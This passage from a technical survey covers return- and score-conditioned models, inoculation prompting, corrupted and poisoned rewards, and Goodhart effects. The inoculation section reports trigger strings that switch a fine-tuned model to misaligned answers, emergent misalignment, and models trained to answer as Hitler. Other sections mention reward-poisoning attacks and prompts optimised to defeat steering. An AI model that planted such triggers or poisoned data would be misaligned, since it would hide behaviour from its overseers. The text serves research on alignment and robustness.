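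The experiments supported this. With evenly drawn codes, performance often fell rapidly above 100 dimensions, and the cheetah and walker nearly failed at 750 and 1,000. Bendib and colleagues instead took random stretches of recorded episodes and worked out which code would give each stretch the highest score. Drawing training codes from a distribution fitted to these codes raised performance by 20% on average, and mixing the evenly drawn codes back in lowered it. The more concentrated rewards worked better because the test tasks, such as walking and jumping, resembled things the robot could do. But behaviours that are possible but rarely recorded get less training.

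The objection is therefore fairly strong for users whose wishes resemble the training rewards and the recorded behaviour. It is much weaker for unusual wishes, because the model can handle a reward badly if it had too little training on it, even when that reward belongs to the family.

Neither relabeling nor training on more rewards can make up for variables or behaviour missing from the log. According to *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), policies trained on a fixed dataset may choose actions outside it and generalise incorrectly.

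## Language models conditioned on scores and quality labels

Engineers can label a language model's training text much as they label a robot's episodes. A classifier, reward model or human rater scores each passage. Engineers put the score in front of the passage and train the model as usual to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Later, to get high-scoring text, a user puts a high score in front of the request.

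Conditioning language models on scores and quality labels grew out of CTRL, a 2019 language model. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), CTRL's training documents began with codes for properties such as their source, so users could ask for text from a particular source. A model trained with scores in place of sources is the text equivalent of a return-conditioned model.

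### Good and bad tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put one of two tokens, good or bad, in front of every sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score reached a threshold. They ran three separate experiments with different scorers:

| Aim | Scorer | What "good" stood for |
|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive text | Detoxify, a learned classifier | low estimated probability of toxicity |
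| No personal details | Scrubadub, which combines pattern rules with a learned name detector | few detected names, addresses and so on |
| Tidy Python code | pycodestyle, a rule-based checker | few breaches of a style guide |

The same two tokens therefore had three different meanings, which they could only have got from training because the networks started from random weights. In the third experiment, a neat line of code that gave the wrong answer still counted as good.

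Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. When they asked for good text, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Removing low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. With labels, the model can learn from bad text without imitating it at runtime.

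The good token did not fully determine what the model wrote. In another test, a second language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. The labelled models resisted these prompts much better than ordinary models did, but their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

### Labels that record a rank

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) starts from a trained model, GPT-2, and labels text that the model itself writes:

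1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a scorer rates the results.
2. A program sorts all the text collected so far by score and divides it into equal groups, usually five, each with its own token.
3. The model trains on every group with the tokens in place, under a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.
4. It writes more text under the top token, and the cycle repeats.

With Google's Perspective toxicity scorer, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 3.5%. Training on the top group alone reduced toxicity further but made the text much less fluent and varied.

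A Quark token stands for a rank rather than a fixed score. As the collected text improved, the text under every token became less toxic, so the top token stood for a higher standard by the end. Within each round, toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best, which is good evidence that the tokens controlled the order of the scores.

### Several attributes at once

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the user request levels of several attributes, such as helpfulness and humour. Human raters first score a set of responses. A second model learns to predict those ratings and is used to label much more data, and the main model then trains on the labelled responses. In *HelpSteer* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter model predicted nine attributes on a scale from 0 to 4, and the main model had up to 70 billion parameters. Nine attributes with five levels each allow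 almost two million combinations, so most combinations have few or no exact examples in the training data.

*Rewards-in-Context* (2024) puts scores from several reward models into the prompt. As with preference weights for robots, the user's priorities must be translated into scores that can occur together.

Training on labels does not ensure that a response has the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM does not explicitly enforce them, and describes a second version that aims for an ideal distribution. For a prompt $x$, response $y$ and requested attributes $a$, Bayes' rule gives

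$$P(y \mid a,x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x,y)$$

The last term is the scorer's estimate of how likely the response is to have those attributes. The original SteerLM model writes several responses to each prompt, and further training moves the new model's probabilities towards the ideal ones.

### Quality labels in recent pretraining

Work from 2026 uses much larger models and richer labels. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model judge documents for qualities such as expertise, accuracy and writing style. They put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of each document and trained 7.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics or code. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved under each label:

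| Label at runtime | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| Model trained without labels | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

Labelling helped on all four tests, but asking for "high" never gave the best results. On code, asking for "medium-low" worked best. Only about 3.5% of the code documents had the top label, and those documents tended to be templated and narrow in style. Asking for "high" also produced more programs that relied on libraries missing from the test environment. The judge used criteria for general writing, so a "high" label did not measure whether code worked.

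In a related test, the label "high" cut the MBPP score from 49.6 to 21.8, mainly because the model gave functions longer, more descriptive names than the ones the test program called. When the researchers supplied the expected names, the same label raised the score from 52.1 to 59.4.

A designer who chooses a few labels before pretraining may later want others. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by using 844 labels, each of which can be on, off or unspecified for the next stretch of text. They built the labels from features found in another language model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate parts.

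They also keep the labels out of the text. To see why, let $f$ be a property of the text, such as whether it comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer $f$ from what it has read so far:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_f P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, f)\,P(f \mid \text{text})$$

The prompt's writer can therefore change the model's estimate of $f$, perhaps with a few Reddit-like sentences. The model doesn't have to estimate $f$ if it receives it as a separate input. Castillo and colleagues process the labels in a separate network, which influences the text but receives nothing from it. Their three-billion-parameter model followed requests more strongly than comparable open models steered by prompts or by changes to their internal activity. It was also more resistant to prompts optimised to defeat the steering.

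### Inoculation prompting

Conditional training usually names the wanted behaviour at runtime. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) instead train with an instruction that names an unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out at runtime.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were written in Spanish and in capital letters. Every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When given other requests without that instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in English, often still in capitals. A model trained on the same answers without the instruction learned both habits, so the difference came from the instruction.

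Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. The training error is large only where the model gives the recorded text a low probability, so if the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

The method also works against emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour in three data sets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

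These results support the view that training context affects what a model learns from the same text, though not every context worked. With the insecure code, a coding instruction that didn't mention the fault had no protective effect, and neither did a meaningless string of symbols.

A similar string did work as a switch in another of their experiments. It appeared in 6,000 examples of insecure code and was absent from 6,000 examples of secure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned ones when it was not. The results probably differed because a network learns to use an input only if that input varies with what the network has to predict, as with descriptions of a reward function. Korbak and colleagues' tokens also met this condition, because some sentences were good and others bad.

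*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. In data that mixed clean examples with examples containing an unwanted trait, giving the clean ones a neutral prompt reduced leakage of the trait on average across six tests, and giving them a variety of prompts reduced it further. However, in a test with poetic style, the single neutral prompt increased leakage.

### Giving a new symbol a meaning first

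A symbol with no prior meaning can also inoculate if earlier training gives it a meaning. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

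O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this on a larger scale. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained it on documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a mode named by that token. They then trained the model to give risky advice, with the token in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). When tested without the token, the model gave bad answers to 21% of questions like those in training, and its average rate on six broader tests was 17%. A model trained with the same prompts but without the documents had rates of 49% and 41%, so the documents gave the token its effect.

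Some of the effect did not depend on the documents' subject, since documents that described the token's mode as talking about baking, for example, also reduced misbehaviour, though by less. The method did not beat ordinary inoculation prompting overall, and it did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model.

The token's meaning also spread to ordinary words. When O'Brien and colleagues told the model it was in "quarantine mode", without using the new token, the rates rose to 51% and 37%. "Sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects. None of these prompts had raised misbehaviour before the training on risky advice. However, the prompts repeated the sentence pattern of the training prompts, which may explain part of the increase.

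Behaviour trained under an ordinary inoculation prompt can leak to other prompts in the same way. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models learned to answer personal questions as Hitler under an instruction to answer like a well-known person from the 20th century. They never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time with the training instruction and often with close paraphrases of it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that even prompts that seem to have the opposite meaning can bring the behaviour back, and that the similarity between two prompts' hidden states helps predict whether it returns.

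A training context therefore affects a range of related inputs, and the network's earlier training helps determine which inputs are related. This makes it hard to defend, for a pretrained language model, the strong claim that training context alone decides what an input means.

### When the scorer is wrong

Most of these scorers are learned models, and their errors become part of the label's meaning. In Bayes' rule, the errors enter through $P(\text{good} \mid \text{text})$, the probability that the scorer labels the text good.

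Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are offensive and the scorer marks 80 of them as bad. Another 100 are harmless sentences in a dialect, and the scorer wrongly marks 40 of those as bad. The good group then contains 880 sentences, of which 20 are offensive and 60 are harmless dialect. Asking for good text cuts the share of offensive sentences from 10% to 2.3%, but it also unintentionally cuts the share of harmless dialect sentences from 10% to 6.8%.

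More text labelled by the same scorer would help the model learn the scorer's consistent mistake about dialect more exactly. Random mistakes mostly blur the difference between the labels, but a consistent mistake gives the model a pattern to learn.

Testing the model with the same scorer would hide both problems. In this example, that scorer would label no sentences bad in an ideal model's good text. Korbak and colleagues scored their models' output with the scorers used in training, so the fall in toxicity shows that the model learned Detoxify's standard. The fall is weaker evidence about what people would find offensive. Lu and colleagues also asked human raters, who judged Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. These ratings support the direction of the improvement, though Lu and colleagues warn that their models inherit the Perspective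 scorer's biases.

### Words that already have a meaning

Cui and colleagues wrote their labels in ordinary English, and a model trained on a lot of English text may have associations with "high" before it is trained on any labelled documents. In a second version, they replaced the label with a short critique, such as praise for a document's accuracy and clear structure.

They also gave these prefixes to a model trained without any labels. With the best of the five labels or no prefix, this model averaged 46.8 across eight tests, and with the best critique it averaged 49.6. The model trained on critiques averaged 55.7. The wording alone therefore seems to have added about three points, and training on critiques added about six more. These figures are rough because the researchers chose the best critique by trying 50 of them on these same tests.

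A label's written description can also be a poor guide to its effect. Castillo and colleagues tried to turn a user's sentence into label settings by matching it to written descriptions of the labels. They compared these settings with ones calculated from examples of the requested behaviour, using a measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The settings from matching scored 0.03, and a correction learned from other requests raised this to 0.41.

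One way to avoid a word's prior meaning is to enter the score as a number. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, a forum post about a software tool, describes a layer that turns a score directly into a vector. The layer has to learn what the number stands for, but even a new input can become linked to familiar words during training, as happened with O'Brien and colleagues' token.

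### Separating the two sources of meaning

A direct test would exchange the labels. Researchers could take three copies of one pretrained model and train them on the same scored passages:

| Copy | Label on high-scoring text | Label on low-scoring text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | bad |
| 2 | bad | good |
| 3 | new token A | new token B |

They would then ask each copy for text under both of its labels. For each copy, let $D$ be the average score under the label that marked high-scoring text, minus the average score under the other. If the trained meaning contributes $T$ and the prior meaning contributes $P$, and the two simply add, then

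$$D_1 = T + P \qquad D_2 = T - P$$

For example, differences of 30 and 22 points would give $T = 26$ and $P = 4$, so copy 3 should have a difference of about 26. A very different result would mean the two sources do not simply add, perhaps because a familiar word makes the trained pattern easier to learn. Repeating the test with more labelled text would show whether training gradually overrides the old meaning.

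The researchers should also use human raters or a separate test to measure qualities that the scorer ignores. Suppose the scorer checks only whether code is tidy, but copy 1 also writes more correct code when asked for "good". If correctness improves as much in copy 3 under token A, tidy code in the training data probably also tended to be correct. If it improves only in copy 1, the improvement probably comes from what "good" already meant in English.

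## Where a wrong reward enters and what can soften it

A robot's return label can be wrong in the same way as a text scorer's label, and the model then learns the mistake as part of the label's meaning. Errors can also come from how the rewards are added up, from the recordings, and from the number the user types.

### Five sources of error and their remedies

| Source of error | Example | Remedy |
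|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The delivery robot's scanner counts a parcel twice if the robot scans it twice | Recompute the labels from delivery receipts and retrain |
| Summing and horizon | Standing still for a long time earns as much as hopping briefly and falling | Relabel with separate totals or a different period, and retrain |
| Missing component | Blocking a fire exit costs nothing | Relabel if the log includes the robot's position, otherwise record new episodes |
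| Behaviour data | Every recorded win in a game was against a weak opponent | Record games against stronger opponents |
| User's target | The user asks for 10 when only lucky gambles earned 10 | Type a different number |

The summing example uses Hopper's real reward, which *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives in full. At each step, the robot earns 1 for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a tiny penalty for effort. Ignoring effort, a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 1,000, and one that hops at a speed of 2 and falls after 333 steps earns 999. Each step's reward looks sensible, but the totals are too close for the target to distinguish the two episodes. The horizon can also exclude later outcomes. The film-rating labels in Wang's audit add up only the next 20 ratings, so they would not reflect a viewer getting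 bored and leaving after the thirtieth film.

A missing reward component can become an extra label only if the log contains enough data to compute it. Errors in the behaviour data are usually the hardest to fix. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* warns that wins against weak opponents may teach a model only to exploit weak play. Worst-case labels would help only if the log showed how a strong opponent plays. Gaps in the recordings can also compound over an episode. According to *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), poor coverage of whole sequences raises the upper bound on estimation error exponentially.

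At runtime, the user can properly correct only a badly chosen target. Entering a different target can sometimes work around a bad label, as when the delivery robot's user typed 2 to get a careful trip, but only if the log happens to pair that target with the behavior the user wants.

### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

If the labels give the target its meaning, training on wrong labels should make the agent behave worse. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, training about 16,000 agents across five offline methods. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards' negatives. For the decision transformer, they drew the target from the top tenth of returns, calculated with the same reward as the labels, and subtracted that reward from the target at runtime.

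These are some of the scores under the true reward, where 100 is expert performance. ATAC, like CQL, is a value-based method that keeps its estimates low where there is little data.

| Recordings and method | True labels | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert: decision transformer | 78.8 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert: ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
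| HalfCheetah, medium-expert: CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Hopper, medium: decision transformer | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Hopper, medium: ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium: CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay: decision transformer | 84.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay: ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay: CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

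On HalfCheetah, the decision transformer seems almost immune to wrong labels, apparently because it does not follow its return target. Negating every label keeps the same episodes grouped together, so a high target under negated labels should select the same episodes as a low target under true ones. The top tenth of negated returns belongs to the slowest tenth of the recordings. A model that followed its target would therefore have scored about 40 at most, roughly the level of the middling controller that produced the slower half of the data. The decision transformer scored 78.3, above the recordings' average of 64.4.

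The weak response to return targets that tracking tests found on some data sets looks like an advantage here because it protected the robot from a wrong label. It would also have kept a user who really wanted a slow run from getting one. ATAC and CQL scored close to 40 with negated rewards, which is worse for anyone who wants speed but shows that the labels affected what the two methods learned.

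With zero rewards, every label is the same, so the decision transformer simply imitates the data, using past steps as context. The gap between the true and zero columns therefore roughly measures how much the labels contributed. It is 23 points on Hopper's medium-replay data and zero on the other two data sets. The Hopper comparison is slightly confounded because Li and colleagues left the final, falling steps out of the data when they used wrong rewards.

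Random rewards can still carry information about the true return. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average a half, so their sum over an episode is roughly half the number of steps. For robots that can fall, this label mostly measures how long the robot stayed up, and longer episodes tend to have higher true returns. On Walker's medium-replay data, the decision transformer did better with random labels (62.0) than with true ones (56.3). HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so its random labels are close to noise.

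The experiments also included 15 robot-arm tasks, with 10 clean demonstrations and 100 noisy ones for each. The decision transformer's success rate hardly depended on the reward. With each of the four kinds of label, it opened a door every time, and it picked up an object and placed it correctly 6% of the time.

### Why wrong rewards can still produce good behaviour

The explanation that Li and colleagues give for the value-based methods has two parts. One is pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical pessimistic estimate of an action's value:

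$$\text{estimated reward} + \text{estimated value of what follows} - \text{penalty}$$

The penalty is large for actions the recordings contain little information about. If an engineer sets every reward to zero, only the penalties are left, so the best policy is the one that stays closest to what the recordings cover well for the whole episode. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

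The other part is a helpful bias in the data. In their example, an agent moves around a grid with a key and lava. Recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Staying within the recordings for as long as possible therefore means going to the key. A pessimistic learner went to the key under all three wrong rewards, while a plain imitator failed.

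A decision transformer has no such penalty, but it stays near the recordings because it imitates them, and it does well with wrong labels when most of the recorded behavior is good. Varied data weaken this protection. The medium-replay recordings come from an agent at many stages of learning, so they contain many ways of staying upright, including poor ones. All three methods in the table did worse there without the true reward.

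The original decision transformer tracked its target best on medium-replay data, because that data included different levels of skill to choose between. This variety lets the target influence the model's behavior, but it also means a wrong label can do more harm.

### Spoiling part of the reward log

A real log is more likely to contain scattered errors than a complete reversal. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, altered 30% of the recorded rewards. In one version they replaced these rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because they had noticed that smaller noise did little damage. In the other they reversed the sign of each altered reward.

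| Data and damage | Plain imitation | CQL | RIQL | Decision transformer | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small data sets, random noise | 38.9 | 3.8 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |
| Small data sets, reversed signs | 38.9 | 4.3 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 61.5 |
| Full walking-robot data, random noise | 28.7 | 37.2 | 60.4 | 52.3 | 59.0 |

RIQL is a value-based method built to withstand corrupted data. The small data sets cover walking robots, a robot hand and a robot kitchen, and keep as little as 1% of the original recordings. Plain imitation ignores rewards, so corrupted rewards cannot affect it.

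The decision transformer clearly beat both value-based methods on the small data sets. But CQL also did very badly there when Xu and colleagues corrupted the states or actions instead of the rewards, so much of its trouble may have come from having so little data. On the full walking-robot data, RIQL beat the decision transformer, and Xu and colleagues suspect that RIQL would have improved further with more training.

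One study attributes the decision transformer's robustness to the size of the network, its memory of earlier steps and the return labels. The labels mattered more for the walking robots than in the kitchen tasks, where rewards are rare and a longer memory helped.

Adding up rewards may also help, because it lets noise cancel. Suppose a robot earns 3 per step for 1,000 steps, so its true return is 3,000. Replacing 300 of those rewards with noise that averages zero lowers the expected label to 2,100. The standard deviation of the noise in the label is

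$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{3}} \times \sqrt{300} = 300$$

An episode that truly earned 1,500 would get a label of around 1,050, so the noise would rarely reverse the ranking of the two episodes. In a single corrupted step, however, the noise has a standard deviation of about 17, which is much larger than a reward of 3. Value-based methods learn from single steps and need a lot of data to average out this noise, which is consistent with RIQL's better result on the full data.

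Reversing 30% of the reward signs has a similar effect. The label of 3,000 becomes about 1,200 and the label of 1,500 becomes about 600. The labels keep their order but shrink, so a user who typed 3,000 would be asking for a higher return than any of them.

The robust version in the last column predicts rewards as well as actions. It weights each example by $e^{-\beta\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is the prediction error, so examples with large errors count less. Halfway through training, it starts replacing rewards that are far from its predictions and recomputing the returns-to-go. This works because most logged rewards are correct, so the wrong ones stand out. A scanner that always counted a rescanned parcel twice would produce no outliers, and the network would learn to predict the double count.

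How much a wrong reward matters also depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies a class of mathematically simple tasks. An attacker who alters the rewards can mislead the learner in some of these tasks, but others are intrinsically robust.

### Staying where the reward is reliable

A learned reward is often roughly right on ordinary behaviour but badly wrong on unusual behaviour. This gives engineers another reason to keep a policy close to its data. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024), a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences could choose only actions that the recorded data supported. During training, its performance on the learned reward and on the true reward moved together. With less restrictive methods, performance on the true reward sometimes fell while performance on the learned reward rose.

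*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does something similar for language models. A program generates several answers, subtracts a penalty for unusualness from each answer's reward, and picks the answer with the highest result. A second network predicts the reward model's internal features for each answer, and the penalty grows with the prediction error. The method learns the penalty from prompts alone, with no new human ratings.

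None of this helps if the reward scores ordinary behaviour incorrectly. If robots in the log routinely blocked the fire exit, a policy that stays close to the log will block it too.

### Norms in human recordings

Some writers on AI alignment see imitation itself as a safeguard. Suppose the designers forgot to penalize breaking vases in the reward function, but the people who recorded the training data never broke one because they knew their employer would mind. A model that imitates these people is unlikely to break a vase, even when the user asks for a high return, because the data contains nothing similar. The same would go for exploiting a bug in the scoring. A system that searches freely for the highest reward lacks this safeguard, since nothing in its reward function penalizes breaking vases.

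By Bayes' rule, an ideal model gives zero probability to any action that never occurs in the recordings, so the reward function can leave out vases as long as nobody in the recordings breaks one.

But this helps only if the recordings are of people who cared about vases. Most of the robot data behind published results came from trained controllers, which were not trained to protect vases. Recordings of people can also contain bad habits. Li and colleagues point out that a method that stays close to its data can reproduce social biases in it, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily remove them.

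Suppose the log does contain the harm, with a broken vase in 100 of 10,000 episodes. If breaking vases is unrelated to the return, a high target leaves the rate at 1%. But if running past the vases saves time, 50 of those 100 episodes might earn the top return, compared with 99 of the other 9,900. Then 50 of the 149 top-return episodes include a broken vase, and an ideal model conditioned on the top return would break one in about a third of its runs. The delivery log has the same problem, since the only trip that delivered four parcels also had the most bumps.

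Unfamiliar situations are harder to assess because the formula doesn't cover states that never occurred in the data. If the vases always stood on the left, the network may have learned to keep right, and it could walk into a vase placed there. Image generators and language models often produce fairly normal output from nonsense prompts, which is a hopeful sign, but a normal-looking action can still be wrong.

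A log with no broken vases can also be misleading. Perhaps a supervisor grabbed the robot's arm and stopped the recording each time the robot got too close to one. The log then shows the approach but not a crash or a recovery. A model that copies the approach with no supervisor nearby ends up in a situation the recordings don't cover. Li and colleagues point out that, in imitation generally, choosing a recorded action at every step does not guarantee that the robot stays in situations the recordings cover.

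They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the vase argument. They removed every step with a safety cost from the data for 16 simulated safety tasks and trained ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safety method for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks where the robot must circle within boundaries, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, even though the filtered data contained no violations. A decision transformer might do worse, since it has no penalty for leaving the data.

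The evidence supports a modest version of the argument. Recordings of careful behavior make many harms less likely, including some that nobody thought to penalize in the reward, but they don't guarantee safety when conditions change or when causing harm increases the reward. The protection can also weaken over time if the model later trains on its own episodes.

### Whether a predictor pushes towards a goal

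A related argument on alignment forums is that a return-conditioned model remains an unbiased predictor because it is trained only to predict what came next in the recordings. If it shifted its predictions towards some goal of its own, they would fit the recordings less well and the training error would rise. Entering a different target return changes the input but not the training objective. A model fine-tuned to earn reward, on this view, instead outputs actions that scored well, and its numbers no longer represent probabilities.

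Proponents expect this to make predictors easier to inspect. They imagine one language model trained to score high on a truth detector that reads its internal activity, and a second trained only to copy the first one's text. The two write the same things, but the first may have learned internal patterns that fool the detector, while the second had no incentive to learn them.

Critics reply that the predicted behaviour may be harmful, and proponents accept this. A model that perfectly predicts a con artist's emails writes fraudulent emails. If the recordings come from people or programs pursuing goals, predicting them well requires working out what would serve those goals, so it involves some goal-directed reasoning. Critics add that engineers know what each kind of model was trained for but not what either is computing, and that both produce actions with consequences.

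An "unbiased" model predicts the recorded actions correctly, but its target can still be a poor forecast of the return. In the log of gambles and safe actions, a model with a target of 10 correctly predicts that episodes labelled 10 began with a gamble, but the gamble returns 10 only one time in ten. Real networks are also less accurate than this ideal, especially at targets with few examples. Many newer designs do more than predict. Q-ALIGN DT and RCDT, for example, add critics that push actions towards higher or lower estimated values, so the argument applies to them only in part.

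Pure prediction seems to remove one source of pressure towards a goal, the training reward. But whether a particular request is safe still depends on the recordings and the label.

### What the user chooses and what the label-maker chooses

When a decision transformer is trained with a single return label, choosing the target at runtime mostly means choosing how much return to ask for. Whoever wrote the labels has already decided what counts toward that return, and the user may have no way of seeing those decisions. For example, if the return is the number of parcels scanned, a label of 3 looks the same whether the scanner counted three parcels or counted one parcel three times.

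The same shift is visible in chatbots. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, two standard ways of training on human preferences, can be read as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes, with a learned preference in place of the return. On that reading, the people who compare answers specify much of the goal before anyone types a request.

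Several things make a wrong reward less of a problem. Judging a finished episode is often easier than writing a rule that anticipates everything a robot might do, and an engineer who discovers a mistake can relabel the old log without recording it again. A user can also try several targets, watch what happens and choose a lower one. If parcels and bumps have separate labels, the user can influence the trade-off between them.

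But each of these depends on somebody noticing the problem. The owner of the delivery robot can ask for new labels after watching it hit a door frame. If the damage is to something that isn't in the log and that the owner doesn't monitor, the robot, given the same target, will keep making trips that cause it.

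## Asking for a high score on a flawed measure

When a label is partly wrong, raising the target may increase the error as well as what the designer wanted to measure. How much true value comes with a higher score depends on how large the errors can get and whether they tend to occur in bad episodes.

### True value plus error

An episode's measured return is $S = X + E$, where $X$ is its true value and $E$ is the scoring error. In the simplest case, $X$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero, so a return of 0 is average. An ideal model given a target of $s$ imitates the episodes labelled $s$, so it achieves the average $X$ among those episodes. This differs from the problem of lucky outcomes because the model can repeat what happened, and only the score is wrong.

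To find that average, choose a number $k$ that makes $X - kS$ uncorrelated with $S$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X - kS,\ S) = \operatorname{Var}(X) - k\,(\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(E)) = 0$$

Since $X$ and $S$ are jointly normal, $X - kS$ is then independent of $S$, and its average stays at zero whatever the score. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = ks = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

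When the true value and the error have equal variance, requesting a score of 4 yields a true value of 2 on average, and the other 2 points are error. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the same request yields an average true value of 1. In both cases, requesting a higher score still raises the average true value.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it also holds approximately when the error is small and bounded but not normally distributed.

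A constant error is a simpler case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a program that picks the highest-scoring output still picks the best one. But a user who enters a target score has to allow for the shift. If every label is 5 points too high, a target of 8 produces a true value of 3.

### When large errors are likelier than large successes

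Suppose true values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, but one episode in 1,000 also has a scoring error. When there is an error, it exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1. A user asks for episodes that score at least a certain amount:

| Minimum score | Share of those episodes with an error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.6% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 47% | 2.8 |
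| 5 | 97% | 0.9 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.3 |

Raising the requested score from 3 to 5 loses most of the true value, because high true values become rare much faster than large errors do. Less than 1% of episodes with a true value above 4 have one above 5, whereas 51% of errors above 4 are also above 5. Almost every high-scoring episode therefore has an ordinary true value and a large error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about requests of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has a finite average.

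The first theorem assumes that the error is subexponential, which means roughly that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. It also assumes that the error's tail is heavier than the true value's by more than a linear factor. Under these conditions, the average true value returns to what it was without selection as the minimum score rises. The second theorem assumes that the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal curve's does, and that true value has no upper limit. The average true value then grows without limit as the minimum score rises.

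The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the same results less formally and adds that a heavy tail in the true value is harmless. If a few episodes really are enormously better than the rest, asking for a high score mostly selects those episodes. The post's technical appendix is *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

The weak point is the independence assumption, which, according to the post, is likely to fail in practice. A reviewer of the post objected that a measure usually works in the ordinary situations for which someone chose it and fails elsewhere. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls.

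Kwa and colleagues show that an error can cause harm even without heavy tails. In their example, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every true value, but it occurs only when the true value is between −1 and 1, where it has a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 can come from a true value of 10, which is a ten-standard-deviation event, or from a true value of 1 and an error of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. Practically every score of 10 therefore comes from a mediocre episode. They say the average true value approaches 0 as the score increases. It appears to approach 1 instead, because episodes with true values near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score, but in either case requesting very high scores stops helping.

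They also checked the tails of some open reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings. One model's scores for 16,000 language-model responses looked roughly normal. This makes heavy-tailed errors less likely there, but it doesn't test independence.

### A log with five glitches

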